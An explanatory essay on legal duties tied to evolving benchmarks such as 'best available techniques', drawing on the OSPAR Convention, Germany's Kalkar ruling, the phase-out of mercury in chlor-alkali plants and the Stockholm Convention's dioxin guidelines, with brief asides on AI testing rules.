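# Best available techniques and best available science: legal duties tied to a benchmark that is kept up to date

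## How can a fixed legal duty follow changing practice?

Lawmakers often regulate a technical field by setting a general standard instead of listing exactly what people must do. They may require the "best available techniques" (BAT), meaning the most effective methods that are proven and that operators can reasonably use, or action in line with the "best available science", meaning the most reliable knowledge at a given time. A technical body then works out what the standard requires and updates its answer as practice changes. Treaties on marine pollution, toxic chemicals and climate change work this way, as do EU rules for factories. Lawmakers who write testing duties for AI models also have to deal with changing practice, because the methods known when they pass a law may be out of date within months.

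Suppose a treaty obliges its member states to make factories use the best available techniques against dust. In 1995 a factory complies by fitting a filter as good as any on the market. By 2025 similar plants have run for years with filters that let through a tenth as much dust, at a cost the industry can bear. The factory no longer meets the duty, even though its filter works as well as it did when new and the treaty's wording has not changed. The states that protect the North-East Atlantic under the OSPAR Convention openly accept this kind of change. OSPAR's *Best Available Techniques (BAT) & Best Environmental Practices (BEP)* defines the techniques as "the latest stage of development (state of the art)" of processes, facilities or methods of operation. Best environmental practice means the most suitable combination of control measures and strategies. OSPAR states that both "will change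 with time" as technology, economic and social factors, and scientific understanding change.

### Conduct, result and due diligence

Lawyers distinguish an obligation of conduct, a duty to make a required effort, from an obligation of result, a duty to reach a stated outcome. A duty to use a good filter is the first kind, and a duty to keep a town's air clean is the second. A factory meets the filter duty if it has the best filter, even if the air gets worse for other reasons, and breaks it if its filter is obsolete, even if the air stays clean.

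The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, relied on this distinction in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. The court repeated a point from an earlier case on genocide, that a state cannot be required to succeed in preventing harm whatever the circumstances but must use "all means reasonably available" to it. It added that the line between the two kinds of obligation is not sharp, that some obligations have features of both, and that neither kind is automatically more demanding. A rule that emissions must stay below the level the best filters achieve combines both kinds, since inspectors measure an outcome but the limit is based on a technique.

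Due diligence is the level of care that an obligation of conduct demands in the circumstances. The International Court of Justice rejected several governments' argument that it was a duty in its own right. The legal scholar Christina Voigt, in a chapter of Tigre, Bonnemann and De Spiegeleir's *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2025), explains that the judges disagreed because the standard must always attach to a main obligation, such as preventing harm or cooperating. Voigt also reads the opinion as the end of an older view that each state could largely decide for itself what due diligence required. Judges now determine it objectively, from factors that include scientific and technological information, international standards, the size and urgency of the risk, and the state's own capabilities. A poor state may therefore have to do less than a rich one at the same time, and both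 may have to do more ten years later, as international courts have confirmed.

### Static reference, dynamic reference and open terms

Lawmakers can tie a rule to a technical document in two ways. A static reference points to one dated version, and a dynamic reference points to the document as it changes. The Standards Council of Canada's *Guidelines for Incorporating Standards by Reference in Regulations* (2018) gives an example of each. One rule requires builders of underground fuel tanks to follow the standard CAN/ULC-S603-14, where "-14" fixes the edition of 2014. If engineers later publish a stricter edition, the legal duty stays the same until the regulator amends the rule. Another rule requires laboratories to measure bio-based carbon by the American standard D6866 "as amended from time to time", so each new edition binds them without further action by the regulator.

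The Council recommends the static form where the regulator wants one exact technical solution, cites a particular clause or table whose number may change, or cannot predict what later editions will contain. It recommends the dynamic form for sectors in rapid technical change, because dated references would soon be obsolete. The dynamic form gives the regulator less control, since the standards body can change what the law requires, or withdraw the standard and leave the rule without a current one to refer to. The Council therefore urges regulators to take part in writing the standards they cite. Whether use of the standard is voluntary or mandatory is a separate choice, and the European Commission has pointed out that lawmakers can combine either with dated or undated references.

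An open term such as "state of the art" refers to the current state of practice rather than to a particular document, so a document that describes the practice is evidence of what the law requires. The chapter on crimes in Prussia's legal code of 1794 already obliged builders to follow the recognised rules of their craft, according to *Technische Regeln im Spannungsfeld zwischen Selbstverwaltung und gesetzlichen Vorgaben* (2005), an article in energie | wasser-praxis, the magazine of the German gas and water association DVGW. German law contains about forty such formulas, according to the same article. They appeal to lawmakers because a parliament that wrote filter efficiencies into a statute would have to amend it with every advance in filters, and parliaments have neither the time nor the engineers to do so.

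### The objection that experts make the law

These devices let people outside parliament change what the law requires. When a committee publishes a stricter edition of a standard and the law refers to it dynamically, every operator acquires a new duty without a vote in parliament. Legal systems differ in how much of this they allow. In Germany, energie | wasser-praxis reports, dynamic references to private standards are considered constitutionally doubtful because parliament may not hand its lawmaking power to private bodies. Canada's Parliament, by contrast, authorised incorporation by reference in all federal regulations in 2015. The US Supreme Court held in *J. W. Hampton* that Congress may not give away its legislative power, but Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power* explains that American courts still let Congress confer significant authority on the executive.

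The European Commission may adapt EU legislation to technical and scientific progress through "delegated acts", but these can affect only non-essential provisions, and the European Parliament and the Council can take the power back, as KAN's *Use of delegated acts in European legislation* explains. (KAN is the German commission that represents occupational safety in standard-setting.) *The Incorporation of Global Standards into the EU as a 'Regulatory Union'*, by the legal scholar Hofmann, warns that standards from outside bodies also enter EU law at points that are "often hidden", which raises questions about legality.

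Another complaint is that legal duties and the burden on firms and the public keep growing because standards always advance with technology. Germany's federal and state leaders adopted a Federal Modernisation Agenda based on this reasoning in December 2025. They ordered a review, up to 30 June 2026, of every reference to outside technical standards in federal and state law, and wanted to keep only the indispensable ones. KAN's *Deletion of references to standards in legal texts jeopardises legal certainty* answers that legislators would then have to write the specifications themselves, or firms would learn what the law required only when a court told them. KAN has an interest in standards, but it is hard to see who except a judge would settle the meaning of an open term if no document defined it.

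German lawmakers often compromise by using a rebuttable presumption. Parliament keeps the open term as the duty and adds a presumption that anyone who follows a named rulebook meets it. An operator may follow other technical rules but must then prove that those are also generally accepted. The presumption has to be rebuttable because a compulsory rulebook would make its authors legislators. In a stricter variant, the rulebook has this effect only after a public authority has published it.

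### The Kalkar decision and the three-step scale

The leading German case on open terms concerned a nuclear reactor. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the authorities may license a plant only if the operator takes every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. In December 1972 they issued the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder, a reactor that produces plutonium as it runs, at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. A nearby farm owner sued. The state's higher administrative court thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, and it referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court. According to *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), the referring court raised the full delegation objection, that the clause violated the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy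 and the rule of law so far as it permitted fast breeders.

The German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the clause in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The judges agreed that parliament must itself make the crucial decisions where basic rights are at stake. Whether to permit nuclear power was such a decision, and parliament had made it by passing the Act, but the exact precautions for a given reactor could stay open. To explain why, the judges compared three kinds of open wording, which German lawyers have since treated as a scale of rising strictness. The definitions below follow energie | wasser-praxis.

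- **Generally accepted rules of technology** are those that the prevailing opinion of specialists, users, consumers and public authorities considers suitable. They have proved themselves in practice, or people expect them to do so soon. Cost counts as part of the ordinary test of proportionality.
- **State of the art** covers advanced methods that, in the prevailing opinion of leading specialists, appear certain to reach the goal of the law. General acceptance is unnecessary. In some fields cost takes second place.
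- **State of science and technology** covers the most advanced methods that leading experts consider necessary on the newest defensible scientific findings. Cost plays no part in averting danger, and precaution takes priority over it.

Each step up brings the law closer to current knowledge and makes it harder to apply. An official who enforces the generally accepted rules need only find out what most practitioners think, but, as the Kalkar judges noted, majority opinion lags behind technical development. Under "state of the art", the official cannot rely on general acceptance and has to assess the methods directly. The appropriate step depends on the danger involved. Marburger (1981), in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, a study of technical risk in law, gives the general rule that the more valuable the thing at risk and the greater the threatened damage, the greater the effort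 the law demands. Reactors are therefore held to the highest standard.

Halstenberg (2025), in *Weg von den allgemein anerkannten Regeln der Technik hin zu ingenieurmäßigen Lösungen*, argues that German building law should abandon the lowest step, the generally accepted rules of technology, because builders already largely work to the state of the art. OSPAR's definition of BAT refers to the "state of the art" and requires "practical suitability", which places it near the middle step. The EU's Code of Practice for AI models similarly separates best practice from the state of the art.

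The Kalkar judges defended open wording mainly because it provides a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". They said that fixing rigid safety figures in the law, even if that were possible, would be a step backwards for safety, because protection would stay at the level set at enactment while knowledge advanced. They accepted that open wording creates some legal uncertainty. They added that the executive is better equipped than parliament to assess risks and keep adjusting safety measures. The executive need not demand absolute certainty that no accident will happen, but the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability it may accept. Parliament remains responsible after it passes the law, and the constitution may require it to reconsider its original decision if new developments call that decision into question.

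This reasoning answers the delegation objection only in part. The judges assumed that a public agency would define the open term and that courts would check its work. A private committee does not answer to an elected government and is less exposed to court review. Court review of agencies also turned out to be limited. In a 1985 judgment on the planned Wyhl nuclear plant, Germany's highest administrative court cited Kalkar and ruled that judges may not substitute their own evaluation of scientific disputes for the executive's. A plaintiffs' brief from a later reactor case, published by the physicians' group IPPNW, quotes the ruling. So when scientists disagree, the agency that applies the benchmark largely decides the matter.

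### What to do and what is known

The International Court of Justice's account of due diligence separates the best available science, meaning what people know, from the techniques operators should use. The court treated the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, as the current source of the best available science on climate harm. Where the evidence shows that serious harm is highly probable, every state must take more care. Technology affects what a state can reasonably do about the harm. The court expects states to use readily available technologies against a risk, but it accepts that cost may be crucial for a state with limited means.

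The best available techniques and the best available science can change independently. If toxicologists discover that a dust thought to be harmless causes cancer, a duty tied to science may tighten even if no better filter exists. A duty to use the best techniques tightens when engineers improve the filter for a dust whose dangers are long established, even if the science of harm has not changed. Cost is part of the judgement about techniques, but the cost of acting on a scientific finding does not affect its reliability. A finding about harm also does not determine which method to use. If a legislature ties a duty to science alone, somebody must still decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear the effort of reducing it.

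### Six features of a scheme

*Best Available Techniques (BAT) for Preventing and Controlling Industrial Pollution* (OECD, 2018) compares the approaches of Russia, South Korea, the United States, the EU, India, China and New Zealand, including the legal status of the techniques and how they are determined. Six features cover those points and also fit duties tied to science. German gas safety law, as it stood in 2005, has all six.

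| Feature | What it settles | German gas installations |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | What the law requires, and of whom | Operators must build and run installations safely |
| Benchmark | The outside measure that gives the duty its content | The generally accepted rules of technology |
| Maintaining body | Who writes and revises the benchmark | DVGW, a private association |
| Trigger for updating | What starts a revision | DVGW's own decision |
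| Legal force | How firmly the benchmark binds | Anyone who follows DVGW's rules presumably complies |
| Permitted exceptions | Who may depart from it, and on what grounds | Operators who prove that other rules are generally accepted, or who ensure safety in another way |

Changing one feature can alter the whole scheme. If a ministry had to publish each DVGW revision before it took legal effect, the government would gain a check on the association, but the law would follow practice more slowly. What triggers a review matters just as much, though it attracts less argument. Canadian standards bodies must review most standards at least every five years. Without a timetable like this, a dynamic reference can leave operators with the same old text as a static one.

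## How does OSPAR define and apply best available techniques?

The OSPAR Convention, a treaty against pollution of the North-East Atlantic, binds fifteen European states and the European Union. It opened for signature in Paris on 22 September 1992 and took effect on 25 March 1998. It replaced the 1972 Oslo Convention on dumping at sea and the 1974 Paris Convention on pollution from land, and is named after both cities. According to OSPAR's *Convention Text* (1992), it covers waters from 36° north, roughly the latitude of Gibraltar, into the Arctic, but not the Baltic or the Mediterranean. Upstream countries such as Switzerland and Luxembourg could also join, because rivers carry their pollution to the sea.

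The convention places duties on governments. A German chemical works has no direct duties under it, but Germany must require authorisation for the works' discharges that reach the sea, or regulate them in some other way, and must send inspectors. The OSPAR Commission, which includes every party, supervises the convention and adopts common measures.

### The duty in Article 2(3)

Article 2(3) requires the parties to adopt "programmes and measures" against pollution that take full account of the latest technological developments and contain deadlines where appropriate. The parties must define how BAT and best environmental practice (BEP) apply within those measures, taking into account criteria in an appendix. When they carry out the measures, they must ensure that polluters apply BAT and BEP "as so defined".

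Those last three words tie the duty to apply BAT to an earlier definition, so the article does not simply order every factory in the region to use the best techniques. Annex I, on pollution from land, adds that the parties must require, "either individually or jointly", BAT for point sources such as a pipe or a chimney, and BEP for both point sources and diffuse ones such as pesticides washing off fields. Annex III has a similar rule for oil and gas installations at sea.

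### The criteria in Appendix 1

OSPAR's Appendix 1 defines BAT as the latest stage of development. "Techniques" include how a plant is designed, built, maintained, operated and dismantled, so a factory with excellent equipment can still fall short through poor maintenance. The appendix also favours technology that produces no waste, where it is available.

Anyone deciding what counts as BAT must give special consideration to five factors. The first is whether operators have recently tried comparable methods with success, which brings in techniques proven at other plants and excludes untested ideas. The second is technological advances and changes in scientific knowledge, so a discovery about harm can affect the choice of technique, even though the convention does not tie the duty to science alone. The third is economic feasibility, but the appendix does not specify whether this means what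 the industry can afford or what one struggling firm can. The fourth is time limits for installation in new and existing plants, which an authority can use to give an old plant longer to adapt. The fifth is the nature and volume of the discharge.

The appendix neither ranks these factors nor provides a formula for combining them. Two conscientious authorities could therefore disagree about the same old factory, one emphasising a cleaner process that works elsewhere and the other the cost of rebuilding. A common measure settles such disagreements in advance.

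If using BAT does not lead to environmentally acceptable results, the parties must apply additional measures. For BEP, the appendix also requires them to redefine the practice. The parties can amend the criteria by a three-quarters vote, whereas amending the main text requires unanimity and then ratification.

### From a general duty to a specific one

The OSPAR Commission turns the general duty into particular requirements through decisions, which can be binding, and recommendations, which cannot. Under its guidelines for preparing them (OSPAR, 2019), a lead country collects information on an industry from the other governments and from trade associations. It then describes the techniques in use and the emissions they achieve, lists candidate techniques, and gives reasons for selecting some of them as BAT. If the lead country proposes limit values, it must explain why plants can meet them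 in the time allowed. A group of lawyers and linguists checks the draft, because a decision must use "shall" or "must" while a recommendation should use words such as "should".

Under Article 13, the Commission aims for unanimity but can adopt a measure by a vote of three quarters of the parties if unanimity cannot be reached. A decision becomes binding 200 days after adoption if three quarters of all parties have accepted it by then. At that point it binds only the parties that voted for it and did not say in writing during the 200 days that they cannot accept it. A party that abstained or voted against can become bound later by notifying its acceptance.

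A government can therefore stay outside the measure that concerns it most. In 2000 the Commission adopted Decision 2000/1 on reducing radioactive discharges, with special emphasis on plants that reprocess nuclear fuel. Twelve states supported it, according to a British government answer in Hansard (2000), the record of the UK Parliament. France and the United Kingdom, the two parties with large reprocessing industries, abstained. OSPAR's *List of Decisions, Recommendations and Other Agreements* (2026) mentions that Luxembourg, which missed the vote, could accept the decision, but mentions no acceptance by France or the United Kingdom. Part of a country can also stay out. In December 2025 Denmark gave notice that the Faroe Islands would not accept two new decisions, one on the water that ships discharge from exhaust-cleaning systems and one on plastic foam from pontoons and buoys.

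The procedure has an advantage over a treaty amendment because willing governments can move ahead without waiting for every parliament. However, the resulting benchmark may not apply to all parties.

### Mercury from chlorine plants, 1980 to 2020

Manufacturers make chlorine and caustic soda by passing an electric current through brine. For most of the twentieth century many European plants used mercury as one of the electrodes, and some of it escaped into air and water. A mercury-free process, which separates the products with a membrane, first ran in a full-scale plant in 1983.

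The Paris Commission (PARCOM), which ran the earlier treaty on pollution from land, had already agreed limits on mercury in plants' waste water, to apply from July 1983 (PARCOM, 1980). Its Decision 90/3, adopted on 14 June 1990, required existing plants to emit no more than 2 grams of mercury to the air per tonne of chlorine capacity by 31 December 1996, unless there was a firm commitment to convert them to a mercury-free process by 2000. A plant with a capacity of 200,000 tonnes a year could thus release 400 kilograms of mercury into the air annually. The decision also recommended closing or converting all mercury plants as soon as practicable, with 2010 as the objective.

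*Status Report* (Maxson, 2006), a study funded through the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, describes how the industry tried to loosen this timetable. In 1999 Euro Chlor, the association of European chlorine producers, proposed 2025 instead of 2010. It argued that a forced phase-out would raise costs by 30% for a large part of the industry without any measurable environmental improvement. The governments reviewed the decision between 1999 and 2001 and voted to leave it unchanged, which kept the 2010 objective but also the limit of 2 grams.

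By then the limit no longer described the best techniques. An EU reference document of December 2001 named the membrane process as BAT, according to OSPAR's *Mercury losses from the Chlor-alkali industry in 2009* (2011). The EU document also listed, for reference only, the best plants still using mercury, which lost 0.17 to 0.3 grams per tonne to the air. OSPAR's limit was about seven to twelve times as high. In another report on the industry, OSPAR acknowledged that although all plants met the limit, it was "not clear" how far their emissions reflected BAT.

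Compliance with the limit is less certain than OSPAR's reports suggest, because Euro Chlor supplied the data and mercury vapour is hard to measure in hot, open-sided halls. Maxson combined industry reports with independent measurements and estimated that EU plants emitted 4 to 5 grams per tonne, compared with the reported figure of about 1 gram. He extrapolated from a few sites, so his estimate may be too high. But OSPAR reported that when one French plant began to measure its ventilation flow in 2008 instead of estimating it, its recorded emissions were about 40% higher. According to the same report, the largest British mercury plant exceeded the limit in 2007 and 2008 even on the official figures.

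The governments missed the 2010 objective by a wide margin. *Mercury losses from the chlor-alkali industry in 2017* (Dening, 2019) shows that 26 plants still used mercury in 2010, with 52% of the 1998 capacity. Thirteen remained in 2017, compared with 48 when PARCOM adopted the decision. The delay did not in itself breach the decision, which only recommended the phase-out. The limit was binding, and Dening reports that every plant was meeting it easily by 2017.

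Mercury emissions from these plants stopped in mid-2018, and OSPAR set Decision 90/3 aside in 2020. OSPAR attributes the phase-out to full implementation of the decision, but there were other causes. The membrane process uses less energy, and most operators had promised to give up mercury by 2020. The European Commission (2010) also expected new, legally binding EU conclusions on BAT to speed up the change. The limit in Decision 90/3 did not change between 1990 and 2020.

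OSPAR took 27 years to replace PARCOM Recommendation 91/4, the 1991 measure that applied BAT to radioactive discharges from nuclear facilities. The new version took effect on 29 June 2018 and calls for governments to report by the end of 2019 and every six years after that (OSPAR, 2018). The Commission amended it in 2022.

### How old is the stock of measures?

Fourteen of the recommendations and decisions on the 2026 list mention best available techniques, or the older term best available technology, in their titles. All fourteen are recommendations, so none is binding. The oldest, from 1990, covers secondary steel plants, and the newest, from 1999, covers one type of PVC. The others cover primary steel, aluminium, pharmaceuticals, wood pulp, organic chemicals, textiles, other metals and further stages of PVC production.

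OSPAR has set aside at least eight of the fourteen, all adopted between 1994 and 1996, which leaves six at most. It sets a measure aside, and no longer follows it, when governments have fulfilled it or when national law or another international body has overtaken it. OSPAR keeps the text on record in case the Commission wants to reinstate the measure.

Counting titles somewhat understates OSPAR's use of BAT. The title of the recommendation on radioactive discharges does not mention BAT, and some binding decisions turned a BAT recommendation into numerical limits. For example, PARCOM recommended techniques for making vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC, in 1996, and OSPAR set emission limits for the same process in 1998 and amended them in 2006. But OSPAR's work on BAT for most factories stopped around the turn of the century. Since 2010 the Commission has mainly adopted measures on threatened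 species, marine protected areas, litter and the offshore industry.

OSPAR's committees must tell the Commission at least every five years which measures need updating and which it could set aside. OSPAR lists reviews of all its measures in 2003, 2007, 2010 and 2017/18. For the BAT recommendations on factories, the main result was that they were removed. In 2020 the committee responsible for hazardous substances was still planning to discuss whether it needed a group to oversee existing measures and propose new ones, according to OSPAR's *Hazardous Substances and Eutrophication Committee (2) 2020* (2020).

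The work probably halted mainly because the EU took it over. The EU's own reference documents cover the same industries, and under OSPAR's guidelines drafters should avoid duplicating them and may replace much of an OSPAR description with a reference to an EU document. This saves effort, but Iceland, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom are outside the EU. OSPAR's lawyers therefore advise checking, before the Commission sets a measure aside, that its replacement applies to every party or that national law fills the gap. Some governments had moved beyond OSPAR's existing measures much earlier. When the convention took effect in 1998, Finland declined to accept several of the old Paris measures because its own legislation had made them outdated.

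### What if there is no measure, or only an old one?

Suppose that in 2005 a chlorine plant emitted 1.5 grams of mercury per tonne. The plant complied with Decision 90/3, but other mercury plants emitted a fraction as much, and the mercury-free process had been in use for two decades. Whether the plant's government was complying with the convention depends on how one reads "as so defined".

On a narrow reading, the government had done enough because the plant met the number in the measure the parties had adopted. Article 13 supports this reading, since the right to decline a decision would mean little if the general duty imposed the same requirement anyway. Where the Commission has adopted nothing, a government would also have no definition to apply and so no specific duty to breach.

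The rest of the text supports the opposite reading. Annex I lets parties require BAT individually as well as jointly, so the lack of a joint measure does not excuse a government from acting alone. Appendix 1 provides for deciding what BAT is "in general or individual cases", which covers an official considering a single permit. And since BAT changes with time, a limit set in 1990 does not establish what BAT was in 2005. On this reading, the right to decline a decision still has a purpose, because a government that declines is not bound by the decision's fixed limit and deadline but must still work out BAT for itself.

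The broader reading is more convincing, but it produces a weak duty. The government in the example could reply that the appendix requires it to consider cost and to allow time for existing plants, and that it had weighed both. Without a current measure, critics would have no agreed figure to cite against it and would have to show that its judgement was unreasonable.

Governments report on their own implementation of the OSPAR Convention, and the OSPAR Commission assesses the reports and can call for steps to bring a party into compliance. Only another party to the convention can start arbitration. The arbitration between Ireland and the United Kingdom that ended in 2003 concerned access to information, so the arbitrators did not have to decide what best available techniques require when OSPAR's own measures do not address the question or are out of date.

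## How does the Stockholm Convention keep its guidelines current?

OSPAR's governments kept the same mercury limit for thirty years. The parties to the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants, a worldwide treaty on toxic chemicals, have revised their guidelines on BAT and BEP more regularly, but the treaty only obliges them to take the guidelines into consideration. Governments adopted the convention in May 2001, and it took effect in May 2004. It has 186 parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025), so it covers both rich industrial states and very poor ones.

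Persistent organic pollutants (POPs) are toxic chemicals that break down slowly, build up in living tissue and travel long distances in air, water and migrating animals. The Stockholm Convention's screening criteria include a half-life of more than two months in water or six months in soil. Because the chemicals become more concentrated at each step of the food chain, people in Arctic communities who live on traditional foods can accumulate pollutants from factories on other continents.

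Most POPs are commercial products, such as pesticides and flame retardants. The parties ban these in the treaty's Annex A or restrict them in Annex B. Annex C covers chemicals that can form by accident, the best known of which are dioxins. Dioxins form when waste or fuel burns incompletely and during the manufacture of some chlorinated substances. The Stockholm Convention's secretariat links them to immune and enzyme disorders and to chloracne, a skin disease.

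Article 5 sets a distant goal for by-products such as dioxins, "continuing minimization and, where feasible, ultimate elimination", and adds more immediate duties about technique. It regulates technique because governments can control how operators burn waste and clean the exhaust gas. A ban on making and trading dioxins would achieve nothing, since nobody produces them for sale, and a ban on every process that creates them would close most incinerators and many metal works.

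### What governments must require and what they must promote

Each party must write an action plan within two years of joining, estimate its releases and review its strategies every five years. Its BAT duties depend on the type of source and whether the plant is new. The treaty text on InforMEA, the UN's portal for environmental agreements, divides them as follows.

| Type of source | New plants | Existing plants |
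|---|---|---|
| Annex C, Part II: waste incinerators, cement kilns that burn hazardous waste, pulp mills that bleach with chlorine, and four metal processes | The government must require BAT, within four years of joining at the latest | The government must promote BAT and BEP |
| Annex C, Part III: open burning of waste, household stoves, crematoria, car engines and others | The government must require BAT if its own action plan identifies the category as needing it, and otherwise promote BAT and BEP | The government must promote BAT and BEP |

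A plant counts as new if its construction or substantial modification began at least one year after the treaty took effect for the country. A country that joined in May 2004 had until May 2008 to make BAT compulsory for new incinerators, but it need only promote BAT at one built in 1995 unless the operator substantially modifies it. The treaty does not define "promote", so a government could plausibly claim that publishing advice is enough. In a country where most dioxins come from burning rubbish in the open, the compulsory part of Article 5 may therefore affect very little of the pollution.

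The Stockholm Convention defines each word of "best available techniques". The "best" technique is the one that protects the whole environment most effectively, so a filter that keeps dioxins out of the air by moving them into a river may not qualify. "Techniques" has the same broad meaning as in OSPAR's appendix. "Available" techniques must be accessible to the operator and developed on a scale that allows the industrial sector to use them "under economically and technically viable conditions", considering costs and advantages. This viability test clearly refers to the sector, unlike OSPAR's test of economic feasibility, so one firm's poor finances are not an excuse. The separate access condition gives more leeway to an operator in a country where nobody sells or repairs the equipment.

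Annex C also gives general guidance on determining BAT. The concept is "not aimed at the prescription of any specific technique or technology", according to the text in the Centre for International Law's *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001), and must take account of the plant, its location and local environmental conditions. Several of the annex's nine general factors match OSPAR's, such as successful use elsewhere and scientific advances, while others concern energy efficiency, accidents and workers' health. When somebody proposes a new plant, governments should first consider alternatives that avoid forming the chemicals.

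A sentence that appears twice in Article 5 links the treaty to the more detailed guidelines. Under it, parties applying BAT and BEP "should take into consideration" both the general guidance in Annex C and the guidelines adopted by the Conference of the Parties, the treaty's governing assembly. This is weaker than the "shall" that the same article uses for the duty to require BAT at new plants. Annex B uses slightly stronger wording for PFOS, a chemical once common in fire-fighting foam. Countries that make or use it "shall take into account, as appropriate," guidance such as that in Annex C.

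A government breaches the treaty if it sets no requirements for new incinerators, whatever the guidelines contain. Requiring a technique that differs from those in the guidelines is not a breach in itself, but a critic can cite the guidelines as evidence that a more effective technique was available.

### The dioxin level for waste incinerators

The guidelines on by-products follow the structure of Annex C, with a chapter for each type of source. The chapter on incinerators in the Stockholm Convention's *Guidance/guidelines by source category*, dated December 2006, begins with alternatives to burning, such as producing less waste and recycling more. It then covers choosing a site, inspecting and sorting waste, burning it, cleaning the exhaust gas, and treating the ash and waste water. Operators should know what their plant can handle, since unsuitable waste can force repeated shutdowns or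 raise emissions.

According to the chapter, a suitable combination of these measures results in a dioxin level in air emissions of no more than 0.1 ng I-TEQ/Nm³ at 11% oxygen. A nanogram (ng) is a billionth of a gram. I-TEQ, or toxic equivalent, is the amount of the most toxic dioxin that would be as harmful as the mixture of dioxins and related furans being measured. Nm³ is a cubic metre of gas at a standard temperature and pressure. At exactly this level, an incinerator that emits 100,000 Nm³ of gas an hour for 8,000 hours a year would release 0.08 grams of toxic equivalent a year.

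Correcting measurements to 11% oxygen prevents operators from meeting the level by diluting the gas with air. Air contains about 21% oxygen, so inspectors multiply the measured concentration by (21 − 11) and divide by 21 minus the measured oxygen percentage. If a plant records 0.06 ng in gas with 16% oxygen, the corrected value is 0.06 × 10 ÷ 5, or 0.12 ng, which exceeds the level.

According to the chapter, a well-designed plant can emit less than the 0.1 ng level in normal operation. A plant that meets the level still produces dioxins, most of which leave in the ash and in the filter cake from waste-water treatment rather than through the chimney. The chapter therefore calls for safe disposal of these residues, for example in specially designed landfills.

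The 0.1 ng level does not bind operators directly. Article 5 lets a government meet its commitments on best available techniques through limit values, so it can write the level into its own law or permits, which incinerators must then follow.

### How experts revise the guidelines

The Conference of the Parties, which normally meets every two years, controls the guidelines, and experts draft them. Decision SC-8/6 of 2017, available on InforMEA, sets out the present procedure. Governments and others nominate experts to a roster that stays open. The same roster serves the convention's Toolkit, a manual governments use to estimate their releases of dioxins and other by-products. The secretariat may invite to a meeting 25 to 30 of these experts, chosen for their expertise and for regional and gender balance, and up to five outsiders if the roster lacks a needed specialism. The experts must meet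 at least once every two years and work electronically in between.

The first workplan under the decision set out a cycle of review. In May 2017 the secretariat asked governments and others for information. Small task teams assessed it and proposed changes, which the experts discussed that autumn. The teams wrote drafts by June 2018, and the secretariat published them for comment that summer and, after a revision, again in the autumn. A second expert meeting was to settle the texts and propose the next workplan before the Conference met in May 2019. According to the list in the Stockholm Convention's *Decisions*, all twelve Conferences up to 2025 adopted at least one decision on BAT and BEP. Old texts are therefore discussed regularly, unlike under OSPAR, where factory measures mostly came up for removal.

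The experts meet regularly, but that does not guarantee that every chapter is revised. In the terms of reference, the parties called the guidelines a "living document" but also said the existing texts "do not require major revision". They directed the experts mainly to updates prompted by the listing of new chemicals. The experts also evaluate improved technologies and recently updated EU reference documents, so a better filter can lead to a change. But revising a chapter that has slowly become outdated is easier to postpone than filling the obvious gap left by a newly listed chemical.

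### The 2025 decision and the drafts of 2026

The twelfth Conference, held in Geneva from 28 April to 9 May 2025, received new or updated guidance on several intentionally produced chemicals, including some flame retardants. It also received revised chapters on two sources of by-products, pulp bleaching with chlorine and certain kinds of chemical production. The experts had published drafts of both chapters in July 2024. The Stockholm Convention's *Unintentional POPs releases archive* lists comments on the pulp chapter from Austria, Guinea, Myanmar, Oman and a Brazilian expert, and comments on the chemical production chapter from the same four countries, Canada and Germany. Only six of the 186 parties commented, though half of the six were developing countries.

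The Conference also welcomed advisory guidance on cleaning up contaminated sites. The guidance took nine years to develop, according to IPEN's *Nations Agree to Ban Toxic Plastic Chemicals*. Advisers to IPEN, a network of environmental groups, helped draft it.

In decision SC-12/5 the Conference welcomed the experts' conclusions and told them to continue under a new workplan. It asked the secretariat to organise one expert meeting, and a second only if money was available, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports. That meeting took place in Geneva from 18 to 20 November 2025, with funds from the European Commission and the Netherlands. According to the Stockholm Convention's *Expert meeting on Best Available Techniques and Best Environmental Practices*, the experts set up task teams and agreed to update three documents:

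- The guidance on short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, will also cover the medium-chain group that the Conference had just banned, with exemptions.
- The guidance on PFOS, PFOA and related substances will also cover long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids, which repel water and grease.
- The guidance on UV-328, which protects plastics from ultraviolet light, will reflect a new exemption for aircraft.

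The experts left open whether to write guidance on the pesticide chlorpyrifos and planned an online meeting to discuss this in June 2026. The secretariat published drafts of the three updates in July 2026 and took comments until 7 September, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Releases from intentional production and use of POPs*. The experts are to submit the final texts to the thirteenth Conference in 2027.

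All three updates follow from a change in the list of chemicals or exemptions, and none concerns dioxins. Updates can also arrive late. The parties listed short-chain paraffins in 2017, and a version of the guidance existed by March 2021, but the experts still had a draft on their agenda in 2024. Exemptions for a newly listed chemical normally expire after five years, so guidance on using the chemical safely during that period is much less useful if it is not ready until the end.

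### Should the guidelines bind governments?

Advisory guidelines are easier for governments to accept than binding rules. Several parties opted out of the Convention's ban on UV-328 because airlines were still taking delivery of aircraft that contained the chemical, and in 2025 the Conference reopened the listing to add an exemption. No government needs to opt out of guidance that it only has to consider. Experts can also correct a figure without starting a treaty amendment or, as with OSPAR's binding decisions, waiting to see which states accept it.

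The strongest reason for flexibility is the difference in wealth between the parties. According to the incinerator chapter, a municipal plant that meets BAT standards has a capital cost of millions to hundreds of millions of US dollars. If every country had to reach 0.1 ng at once, a poor country might keep burning waste in the open, which Article 5 regulates less strictly. But governments could have allowed for poverty in other ways, such as longer deadlines or financial help. The four-year phase-in for new plants already follows that approach.

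However, the guidelines give critics very little to enforce. A government can read the incinerator chapter, reject its dioxin level and still have taken the chapter into consideration. Article 5 does not require the government to publish its reasons, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether it considered the chapter. Requiring governments to explain departures in writing would have closed part of this gap without making the figures compulsory. The EU went further and made its BAT conclusions binding on the authorities that issue permits.

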